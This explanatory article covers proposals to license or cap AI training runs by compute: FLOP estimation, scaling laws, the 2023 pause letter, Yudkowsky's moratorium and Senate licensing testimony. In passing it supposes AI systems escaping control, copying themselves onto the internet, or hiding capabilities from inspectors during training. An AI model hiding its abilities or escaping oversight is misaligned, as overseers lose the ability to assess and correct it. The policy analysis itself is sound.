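# Proposals to ban or license large AI training runs by the computing power they use

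## How the size of a training run is measured and what a threshold does

Since 2023, AI safety advocates have proposed laws and treaties that would ban training an AI system with more than a set amount of computing power, or require a license to do so. They worry that a sufficiently capable system might escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe, and they think it is safest to stop such a system before anyone builds it.

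Most of the proposals rely on the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model. A compute threshold is a limit on that number, with a legal consequence for exceeding it. If the consequence is a ban, the threshold is called a compute cap. Proposed caps differ by as much as a thousandfold, from 10^24 operations in one draft to 10^27 in another.

### Training and the arithmetic in it

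A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a piece of text. The parameters start with random values. During training, a computer runs the model on a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian version of a New York Times article, describes the arithmetic as surprisingly simple, but the amount of it is hard to picture.

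Developers call this stage pre-training, and it usually takes most of the computation. In post-training, they keep adjusting the same parameters by other methods, mainly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the process strengthens whatever led to good attempts. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists what models learn at this stage, including how to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Running the finished model to get answers, called inference, also uses computation, but a training threshold does not normally include it.

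The size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, it uses. Each operation is one arithmetic step on numbers that a computer stores as a string of digits and an exponent. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, gives the example of 12.345, which becomes 12345 × 10^-3. The speed of a chip, or of a cluster of connected chips, is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The article compares FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to the car's speed. A slow cluster can complete a large training run if it runs for long enough, just as a slow car can cover a long distance. Many documents write FLOPS for the speed and FLOPs for the plural of the amount, which causes much confusion.

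### Counting from the model and counting from the hardware

Someone who knows the size of the model and of its training data can estimate the total with a short rule:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token the model processes in training. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters means going back through the model, which takes about twice as much computation and adds 4 FLOP.

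DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a convenient example because the company published the inputs. The model has 671 billion parameters, but its design brings only 37 billion of them into play for any one token, and only those active parameters enter the count. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

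The rule leaves out some smaller items, such as the extra arithmetic for relating distant parts of a long text, and does not cover all of post-training. DeepSeek later built a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, from V3. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, estimates R1's training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

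The other method needs no knowledge of the model at all, only of the machines:

training FLOP ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It stays well below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022 that has become a common yardstick, has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s in the number format that developers commonly use for training. Suppose a company runs 10,000 of them at 40 per cent utilisation for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

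10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

That is roughly ten times DeepSeek-V3.

The length of a training run has a practical limit. The research nonprofit Epoch AI finds economic reasons to think that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money, because a company that started later with better chips and methods could overtake an earlier run. Epoch estimates that increases in run length have supplied about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Once developers reach the limit, further growth has to come from more chips or faster ones.

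Outsiders rarely have all the inputs for either formula. Epoch AI keeps a large public database of estimates, and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* reproduces its method. Epoch's researchers count from the model where they can, because with the hardware method they have to guess at utilisation. When they lack both kinds of detail, they may infer a figure from a model's test scores. They grade each estimate and expect the true value to lie, nine times out of ten, within a factor of 3 for the best-documented models, 10 for the next grade and about 31 for the speculative ones. According to Our World in Data, about half of the 1,102 models that Epoch classes as notable have no figure, and many of those are among the newest leading models.

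GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how uncertain these estimates are. It has the highest estimate in the database, about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI training. The GPUs were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which peaks at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. 100,000 of them would take about 110 days to reach the estimate at 40 per cent utilisation, or almost six months at 25 per cent, and both are plausible lengths for a training run. The developer doesn't face this uncertainty, because it chooses the model, the data and the chips.

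### Why more computation has tended to mean more capability

The link between this count and a model's abilities is empirical. Developers follow the progress of training through a quantity called loss, which is high when the model gave little probability to the words that actually came next and low when it gave them a lot. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues documented that loss falls along a smooth curve as training computation rises, provided that the model and its data grow in step. The curve is a power law, and researchers call regularities of this sort scaling laws:

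loss ≈ a × C^(-b)

Here C is the training computation, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Kaplan and colleagues found b to be about 0.05, so ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(-0.05), or about 0.89, from any starting point on the curve. A company can train a few small models cheaply, extend the curve fitted to their results, and predict the loss of a far larger model before paying to train it.

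Users learn very little from an 11 per cent drop in loss, though. As MIRI observes, people still have to connect loss to things they care about, for instance through test scores, and tests often match real work badly. To illustrate the connection, Bhatia had three generations of OpenAI's models continue the same opening about what Albert Einstein is known for. GPT-1, trained with 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, produced an aimless telephone conversation between an Albert and a Veronica. GPT-2, trained with about 300 times as much computation, wrote a biography that stayed on topic but gave Einstein's birthplace as Berlin instead of Ulm. GPT-3.5, trained with 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, wrote a short and mostly sensible summary. OpenAI also changed its data and methods between these models, so computation does not explain all of the improvement.

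Scaling laws hold for fixed methods and fixed data quality. Both keep improving, so a given ability requires less computation over time. Companies have meanwhile kept buying more computation, and Epoch AI estimates that the amount used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

### From 10^22 to 10^27

Each row in the table below represents ten times as much compute as the row above it. The chip counts use the hardware formula and assume a 100-day run at 40 per cent utilisation. The costs scale MIRI's figure of around a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP in proportion to compute. They approximate what a run would cost on recent chips, and the developers of the older models paid more. This method probably overstates the cost of the largest runs. Poleg's chart *The price of the frontier*, drawn from Epoch's data, shows the most expensive runs to date costing hundreds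 of millions of dollars.

| Training computation | H100s needed for 100 days | Rough cost | Models near this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 3 | $10,000 | GPT-2 (2019), at half this amount |
| 10^23 FLOP | 30 | $100,000 | GPT-3 (2020), about 3 × 10^23 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | $1 million | GPT-3.5 (2022), 2.6 × 10^24; DeepSeek-V3 (2024), 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | $10 million | Llama 3 70B (2024), just under; GPT-4 (2023), 2.1 × 10^25 |
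| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | $100 million | Grok 3 (2025), several times this amount; Grok 4 (2025), about 5 × 10^26 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | up to $1 billion | GPT-6 Astra (2026), 9.4 × 10^26 |

A university department or a well-funded hobbyist could carry out the smallest training runs in the table. The largest belong to a few companies, and their number is growing. In February 2025, Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, became the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations. Epoch projected that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

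Not every leading developer trains on the largest scale. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the state of the art, had each used less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the remark in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Models that compete for the same customers can thus be almost a full row apart, or more.

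### What a threshold can trigger

Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a country whose law sets a threshold at 10^25. If the law requires disclosure, the company must tell the authorities about the run, and may have to test the model and report the results, but it can begin without approval. If the law requires approval, which many people call licensing, the company cannot start until an authority agrees, and the authority can attach conditions such as monitoring or a right to halt the run midway. If the threshold is a cap, the company cannot apply for permission to exceed it and must shrink the run below 10^25 FLOP or abandon it.

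A single scheme can combine these. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, requires approval and monitoring for runs from 10^22 FLOP and prohibits runs above 10^24, with room for exceptions in areas such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Pistillo and colleagues would use a compute threshold only as a filter to pick out models for closer examination, and they warn against treating it as an end in itself.

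Choosing the wrong threshold matters more when the rule it triggers is stricter. A disclosure threshold that is too low creates unnecessary paperwork. A cap that is too low forbids useful and harmless models, and MIRI accepts that this could mean losing a huge amount of value. If the cap is too high, it could allow the system it was meant to prevent.

### What a threshold can limit

Lawmakers can also limit a cluster's speed, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint for a worldwide pause on large training runs, notes that regulatory proposals often cite a speed for clusters, such as 10^20 FLOP/s, alongside a total for runs, such as 10^25 FLOP. But a cluster with a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s, would pass 10^25 FLOP in under three days at 40 per cent utilisation, and could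 reach nearly 10^27 in nine months. To keep a nine-month run under 10^25 FLOP, a speed limit alone would have to be around 10^18 FLOP/s, or 1,000 H100s. A speed limit mostly slows a developer down, which has some value because it gives inspectors longer to notice the run.

Another option is to limit the number of chips in one place. Inspectors can count chips without knowing what software runs on them. MIRI's draft would put any cluster larger than 16 H100s under monitoring, because 16 of them would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. That figure assumes every chip works at its peak throughout. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run would take five years. Developers can get around such a limit by spreading one run over several sites. Newer chips also do more work apiece, so the limit has to be set in H100 equivalents and the conversion kept up to date.

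The law has to specify which computation it covers. Discussions of thresholds usually concern the final training run, which produces a named model. Epoch AI points out that companies spend heavily before that run on experiments at various scales, artificial training data, and models they never release. A limit on the final run would not cover any of this.

### Why the measure had to exist before training

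Most advocates would rather regulate capability itself, but MIRI argues that a model can't be tested until it exists, so a capability rule can take effect only after the model has been built. By then, a sufficiently dangerous model may be impossible to contain. A company fixes the size of a run in advance, when it decides on the model, the data and the chips, so an authority can check the plan before training starts. It can check again during the run, because the amount of computing used rises steadily and predictably. This also makes a computing limit hard to cross by accident, unlike a capability limit.

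Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that, even if timing were no obstacle, testers look for the dangers they can think of, and an advanced system may fail in ways that nobody anticipated. A limit on size applies whether or not anyone has predicted the danger. Such a limit appeals to Pistillo and colleagues partly because training computation is an objective quantity that regulators can verify afterwards, and because its expense keeps small companies and academic researchers outside the rules.

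Companies can predict a model's loss before they train it, but they can't predict its abilities equally well, so a law can't reliably get around the timing problem by referring to forecast abilities. New abilities sometimes arrive in surprising leaps, and nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, meaning an AI that exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. MIRI acknowledges this uncertainty and describes its own cap as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP would not be enough with the methods and data available when the treaty takes effect.

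## Up to spring 2023: the first calls to stop training runs by size

### From measuring training runs to limiting them

OpenAI did much of the early work showing that the size of training runs was worth watching. Its *AI and compute* (May 2018) estimated the computation used for the best-known AI results since 2012 and found that the largest runs had doubled in size every 3.4 months. The series begins with AlexNet, an image-recognition system that trained for five or six days on two graphics cards and used about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. It ends with Go-playing programs that used roughly 300,000 times as much, or about half of what GPT-3 would need in 2020. If the runs had doubled only every two years, the traditional pace of chip improvement, they would have grown sevenfold.

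The researchers measured computation because it is "unusually quantifiable", whereas better algorithms and better data, which also drive progress, are hard to track. They used the total for one model, rather than the speed of a chip or the capacity of a data centre, because they thought that total was most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. In its 2018 advice to governments, OpenAI called for early work on safety and malicious use, and for more public funding for academic researchers as experiments grew expensive, but it did not suggest slowing the trend.

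For years, most people who feared a catastrophe from AI did not call for its development to be slowed. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) complained that her colleagues had spent a decade and a half trying to design a safe superintelligence while dismissing the idea of asking people not to build an unsafe one. By her account, they argued that reckless developers would overtake careful ones who slowed down, that nobody could coordinate the whole world, and that a campaign would antagonise friends inside the AI companies, whose goodwill might matter later.

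Grace answered that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time, and gave human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear energy as examples. The US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. She also objected that people often treat a temporary delay as worthless. Her essay has only one line on limiting computing power, in a list of about ten ways to slow AI. She suggested regulating the production and trade of chips, persuading sellers to hold back, or buying up computing capacity. Grace thought the first guess about whether any of this was wise should be "probably", but she did not claim to know, and she said hardly anyone had thought it through.

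A few months later, in early 2023, OpenAI raised the possibility of a limit in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant AI systems generally smarter than humans. It said that at some point outsiders might need to review a system before its training began, and the leading developers might need to agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute" used for new models. It also wanted major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain scale. The statement gave no date, number or test for when that point would arrive. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared OpenAI to an oil company that carries on as normal while promising to behave superbly about the climate at some unspecified future time.

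### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found, called for a pause in an open letter of 22 March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter quoted OpenAI's passage on independent review and compute growth and added, "We agree. That point is now."

The Future of Life Institute asked for more than the OpenAI statement it had quoted, which spoke of limiting how fast training runs grow. It called on all AI laboratories to stop, immediately and for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released that same month. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". Other AI research could continue. During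 the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols that made systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside auditors would check compliance. The institute also wanted new regulators, whose duties would include tracking large pools of computing power.

The letter eventually had 31,810 signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The text leaked before the institute was ready, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told Murray (2023) that he had signed on the first day even though he doubted that anyone could implement a real pause worldwide. He thought the letter was useful for raising awareness.

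### What "more powerful than GPT-4" meant

The letter did not contain a number. Kahn (2023) noted at once, in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, that it defined neither the "power" of a model nor the method of verification. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, made the same complaint to Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). A laboratory could not have known for certain before a run whether the pause applied, since a model's abilities become clear only after training. Those abilities are also uneven, and a model might write better code than GPT-4 but be worse at law.

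Within days the institute moved towards a compute threshold. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it described the demand as a pause on models "larger" than GPT-4. It said most researchers regarded the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. It still named no figure, which would have been hard to do because OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took. The institute had to rely on an estimate from Epoch AI that GPT-4 took about eight times as much computation as the next largest model, Google's Minerva, and about seventy times as much as GPT-3.

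*The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a blog post written in response to the letter, objected that a limit at GPT-4 mainly bound OpenAI and gave everyone else time to catch up, including companies whose staff had signed. The same Epoch estimate lends support to this objection, since it implies that the nearest rival could have used eight times the computing power of its largest run without crossing the limit. The Future of Life Institute replied to a similar worry, about other countries, that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That may well have been right, but the letter set six months as a minimum, and the reply would be a poor answer for a longer pause.

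On 12 April the institute followed with a policy paper, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), whose proposals did not depend on the laboratories agreeing to stop. One of its seven recommendations was that governments should give developers access to large amounts of specialised computing power only after a comprehensive risk assessment, including a detailed plan to reduce the risks. Regulators would monitor how data centres used their machines, and built-in software on AI chips would alert them to unauthorised large training runs. Large suppliers of chips and cloud computing would have to check who their customers were. The United States already required licences to export such chips to certain countries, but those rules did not cover someone assembling a large cluster within the country, and Chinese companies had got around them by renting computing power from cloud providers.

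The institute's reasons for focusing on computing power were similar to OpenAI's in 2018. Regulators can measure computing power more easily than talent, data or algorithms, and a few companies control the supply of advanced chips. The paper left a future national agency to set the threshold. Its proposal amounted to an early sketch of an approval requirement and did not include a cap.

### Yudkowsky's falling ceiling

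Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little, as he explained in TIME on 29 March 2023. He expected that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He argued that nobody could calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lay, and that a laboratory might cross one without noticing. Researchers would have to make superhuman AI safe on the first try, since nobody would survive a failure to learn from it. The field had taken more than sixty years to reach its present abilities, and he thought this safety work could easily take half as long, so on his premises a six-month pause would achieve almost nothing.

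Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He considered one exception, for systems trained only on problems in biology and not on text from the internet, but said he would drop it if it complicated matters. States would shut down all large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and put a ceiling on the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI system. The ceiling would fall over the years "to compensate for more efficient training algorithms".

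A fixed ceiling gets weaker as methods improve. Suppose that better algorithms and data halve the computation needed for a given ability every h years. A ceiling L then holds ability constant only if it falls at the same rate:

L(t) = L(0) × 2^(-t/h)

Yudkowsky gave neither a starting figure nor a rate, so these numbers are only an illustration. If the ceiling starts at 10^25 FLOP and h is one year, the ceiling must fall to about 1.25 × 10^24 after three years and about 10^22 after ten. If the authorities leave it at 10^25 for those ten years, a developer at the limit can build what would have taken 10^28 FLOP at the start.

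At first the ceiling binds only a few companies with thousands of chips, but if it falls to 10^22 FLOP it also binds university departments and some hobbyists. Yudkowsky did not propose to stop research on algorithms, so the ceiling would have to keep falling to offset whatever that research achieved, and nobody knows how far. In an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, Tegmark pointed out that a human brain does many things GPT-4 cannot while running on about 20 watts. He concluded that developers were making up for very poor software with far more hardware than the task requires. If he is right, the ceiling might have to fall a very long way.

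### Enforcement by force

The passage that attracted most attention concerned countries outside the agreement. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that if intelligence showed such a country was building a cluster, other states should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that they should accept some risk of nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

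Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, and Yudkowsky added clarifications on 30 and 31 March. He wanted to keep the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He was referring to the risk that a nuclear-armed country might retaliate after a conventional strike on its data centre. He thought the allies should announce their position well in advance, because a government that expected them to back down might build the cluster, and the allies might then bomb it anyway. He argued that all law ultimately rests on force, and he preferred to be open about what that could involve.

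Critics observed that treaties normally bind only the states that sign them. Yudkowsky granted that striking a non-signatory would be extraordinary, but cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He thought a plan that needed every country's consent would be impossible. He believed a coalition of nuclear powers could carry out an extraordinary plan without that consent, though he did not expect them to do so.

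The Osirak comparison is fairly weak, because Israel struck a single unfinished reactor in a country without nuclear weapons, while Yudkowsky's hardest case is a strike on a data centre in a country that has them. His argument for risking nuclear war depends almost entirely on his near-certainty that the alternative is extinction. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could support a ceiling on the size of training runs and still refuse to take that risk.

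### A pause and a permanent limit

The two proposals differ in more than severity, but they appeared in the news on the same day and people often lumped them together. AEI's *Stop the AI Pause* (2023), a post from an American think tank that favours free markets, attacked both and recommended a pause on dystopian thinking about AI.

The letter asked for a pause of at least six months, which the institute hoped would be enough time to agree on safety protocols. Yudkowsky's moratorium had no scheduled end, because he thought the missing science might take decades. A handful of companies could in principle keep a six-month promise among themselves, and they would have little time to exploit any unused computing capacity that built up, a problem known as compute overhang. An indefinite halt would have to survive changes of government and steadily cheaper training, which is why Yudkowsky's proposal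 includes chip tracking and military enforcement and the letter does not.

The Future of Life Institute and Yudkowsky also proposed different kinds of limit. The institute's limit, "more powerful than GPT-4", was relative to an existing product. Its critics tended to overlook that such a limit needs no adjustment for better algorithms, because it still covers a model that beats GPT-4 with a tenth of the computation. But nobody can reliably tell before training whether a model will exceed it. An absolute ceiling in FLOP, the kind Yudkowsky favored, can be applied in advance, but someone has to keep lowering it as algorithms improve. The institute took on the same problem when it suggested computation as a stand-in for power, and it didn't mention a schedule for reductions. MIRI's later draft treaty followed Yudkowsky in using an absolute ceiling, which it set at 10^24 FLOP.

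### Critics of the letter

Some of the angriest objections came from researchers whom the letter cited. Its first reference was "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the dangers of large language models. The four agreed with several of the institute's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that the harm was already happening and came from what people and corporations do with the systems they deploy. They asked for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.

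Kahn reported that Bender's list of real dangers included concentrated power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information and natural ecosystems. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, worried about mistakes by existing models as companies connected them to the internet. He also suspected that the letter would benefit the companies it was meant to restrain.

Most of these harms have little to do with the size of a training run. Energy use is an exception, and Bender and her co-authors had warned against rushing to build larger models. But a hiring tool can discriminate even if it is tiny, and the pause would have left GPT-4 on sale and connected to the internet. The Future of Life Institute accepted that AI systems of any capacity cause such harms and pointed to other laws it supported against them. It denied that anyone had to choose between the two concerns,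 and legislation can address both. But part of the critics' complaint was that the letter drew attention towards imaginary machines.

Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, called the moratorium a terrible idea because AI was already helping people in education, healthcare and food. He also saw no realistic way to carry it out unless governments enforced it, and he thought it would set an awful precedent for governments to pause a technology they did not understand. The institute, which had already named government action as its fallback, agreed with Ng on what a pause would require but not on whether it was worth having.

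### What the laboratories did

No leading laboratory announced a pause. Mollman (2023) reported that week, in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*, that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to one. An Anthropic spokesperson told Kahn only that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety. By mid-April, Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, had a new AI company, xAI.

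In May the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, but the statement didn't commit them to any specific action. Over the summer Meta released Llama 2, a language model that anyone could download and adapt, and in September Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) compared the supposed pause to a starting gun.

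These events show that the industry kept expanding, but not which laboratories trained which models. The institute had asked for a verifiable pause, but nobody had the means to verify one. OpenAI had not published the size of GPT-4, so outsiders could not reliably tell whether any laboratory had started a larger run by September.

### Tegmark's assessment in September 2023

When the six months ended, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but were trapped in a "race to the bottom", in which no company could stop alone. He still considered the letter a success. He told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause and that his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing a slowdown. As evidence, he cited hearings in the US Senate, the AI safety summit Britain planned to host in November, and polls in which about two-thirds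 of Americans wanted some kind of pause.

The letter had explicitly demanded an immediate pause, so an organiser who later judges it by a lower standard invites some suspicion. Still, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reached a similar verdict, that the organisers had failed to get a pause but might be succeeding in a longer effort to slow AI down. It is hard to say how much of the political activity the letter caused, since ChatGPT alone had given politicians plenty of reason to hold hearings. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the organisers had damaged their standing with the developers they needed to persuade. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, was gloomier about the outcome than Tegmark, complaining in the institute's own *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that there had been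 a lot of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws.

By then Tegmark no longer tied the pause to a number of months. He told The Guardian that developers should stop making models more powerful until they could meet agreed safety standards, and that agreeing on the standards would bring about the pause. The Future of Life Institute now asked governments to register large accumulations of computing power and to require licences for deploying powerful systems. Developers would get a licence only by proving their system safe.

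A licence to deploy comes after training, so Albergotti asked Tegmark whether the danger would already have arrived by the time regulators tested a finished system. Tegmark pointed to research on dangerous viruses, where governments oversee the experiments as well as the products. For AI, he would start with the large clusters of chips, which he compared to plutonium and enriched uranium. Few companies make the chips, and the sites that house them draw megawatts of power and are visible from space.

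## May to December 2023: approval requirements and the first draft treaties

### Licences without a number

The idea of licensing large AI projects reached the US Congress on 16 May 2023, less than two months after the pause letter, when OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three rules they would impose. Altman first proposed an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licences, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. He also wanted independent audits and tests that a model must pass before release, for instance on whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet.

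Senator Jon Ossoff then asked how a law should define the systems that need a licence. Altman thought a compute threshold would be the easiest way, and expected regulators to lower it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a capability threshold, which he considered harder to write but more accurate. Pressed for examples, he suggested a model that can influence a person's behaviour or beliefs, and a model that could help create new biological agents. Almost any chatbot influences its users' beliefs to some degree, so a law based on his first example would have to specify how much influence requires a licence.

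Altman asked the government, in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), to consider licences or registration for the "development and release" of models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". A licence for development could mean that a company needs permission before training a model, whereas the tests he described to Senator Kennedy could only happen after training.

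Six days after the hearing, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, sketched an international version in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would have authority over any project above "a certain capability (or resources like compute) threshold", and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies release their models. Companies could adopt parts of this voluntarily at first, and individual countries could follow. They also suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how fast capability grows each year. In its statement a few months earlier, OpenAI had discussed limiting the growth of compute, which outsiders could check much more easily than capability.

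The post gave no figure for the threshold and opposed requiring licences or audits for models well below it. It compared the risks of existing systems to those of other internet technologies, so the scheme would not have covered GPT-4. The post also opposed a halt, arguing that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and that even this might fail.

Executives whose companies would be among the first to get a licence have an interest in how hard licences are to get. When Senator Cory Booker asked about power being concentrated in a few companies, Altman said he saw dangers, but also a benefit because regulators would have fewer developers to watch. By May 2025 his position had changed, and he and other executives were urging senators to take a hands-off approach, as Lima-Strong noted in *Transcript* (2025).

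Advocates outside the industry wanted a broader scheme. On 25 October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth movement with nearly 900 members, wrote to congressional leaders in support of tiered federal licensing, similar to a plan by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. Their *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023) covered general-purpose systems as well as risky uses of specialised ones, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Developers would have to show that a system was ethical, fair, safe and reliable, and that its benefits outweighed its risks. Evaluators would look for discrimination as well as loss of control, which partly answered critics who had accused the pause letter of ignoring present harms. But the two groups named no compute threshold either, and they required proof only for deployment, so companies could still train any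 model they liked.

### Two thresholds and a way of counting

A July 2023 proposal on the forum LessWrong would have regulated training directly, using two compute thresholds. It would have allowed runs above the lower "Frontier" threshold only if inspectors monitored them, and banned runs above the higher "Horizon" threshold by default. It gave no figure for either threshold.

Its inspectors would work for a state or an international body and have no past or present conflict of interest with the company. They would test the model for dangerous abilities at several points during the run, using a fixed share of the run's computing budget, and could pause training if the model seemed to be becoming too capable for the precautions in place. The company could appeal. A half-trained model has some abilities to test, so this arrangement partly solves the problem that nobody can examine a model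 before it exists. It works only if the inspectors test often enough and the model does not hide what it can do.

Both thresholds would rise slightly every day, so that the end of a pause would not release a sudden jump in capability. Yudkowsky's ceiling, by contrast, was only meant to fall. An international board of experts could vote to lower the thresholds quickly when someone discovered a more efficient method. If the board hesitated, the daily increase and better algorithms would both raise the capability that the limits allowed. A run above the Horizon threshold would need a supermajority of the board and the unanimous consent of the participating governments, so any one government could veto it.

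The proposal was unusually careful about what counts as an operation. Chips can work with long, precise numbers or with short, rough ones, and a short-format operation is quicker but contributes a little less to training. The proposal therefore converted everything to "standard FLOP", with these weights as a starting point:

| Number format | Standard FLOP per multiplication |
|---|---|
| 4-bit | 0.7 |
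| 8-bit | 1.0 |
| 16-bit | 1.2 |
| 32-bit | 1.3 |
| 64-bit | 1.33 |

Ideally, the final weights would come from experiments that train the same model in different number formats and compare how well each version predicts text. Even small differences between the weights change developers' incentives. An H100 does roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit uses up an allowance twice as fast if all operations count equally, but only about 1.7 times as fast with these weights (2 × 1.0 / 1.2).

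The other refinement was to count a model's ancestry:

counted FLOP = this run + all earlier computation that feeds into it

Suppose a company spends 10^24 FLOP adapting a base model that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, using text written by another model that took 5 × 10^24. Under this rule, the final run counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, plus whatever the other model used to write the text. A developer therefore can't stay under a limit by splitting a large run into stages or by training a small model on a large model's output.

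Under the rule, a developer who starts from random values and uses only data that provably existed before September 2021 has no earlier computation to declare. The date presumably reflects how little text on the internet came from capable AI systems before then. The rule is very demanding for anyone using newer data, because it counts the training of any model that may have generated some of that data. Taken literally, it would add GPT-4's entire training run, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, to the total for a developer whose data included a few web pages written with GPT-4. A workable law would need to exempt such text below some minimum share of the training data.

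### One laboratory above the cap

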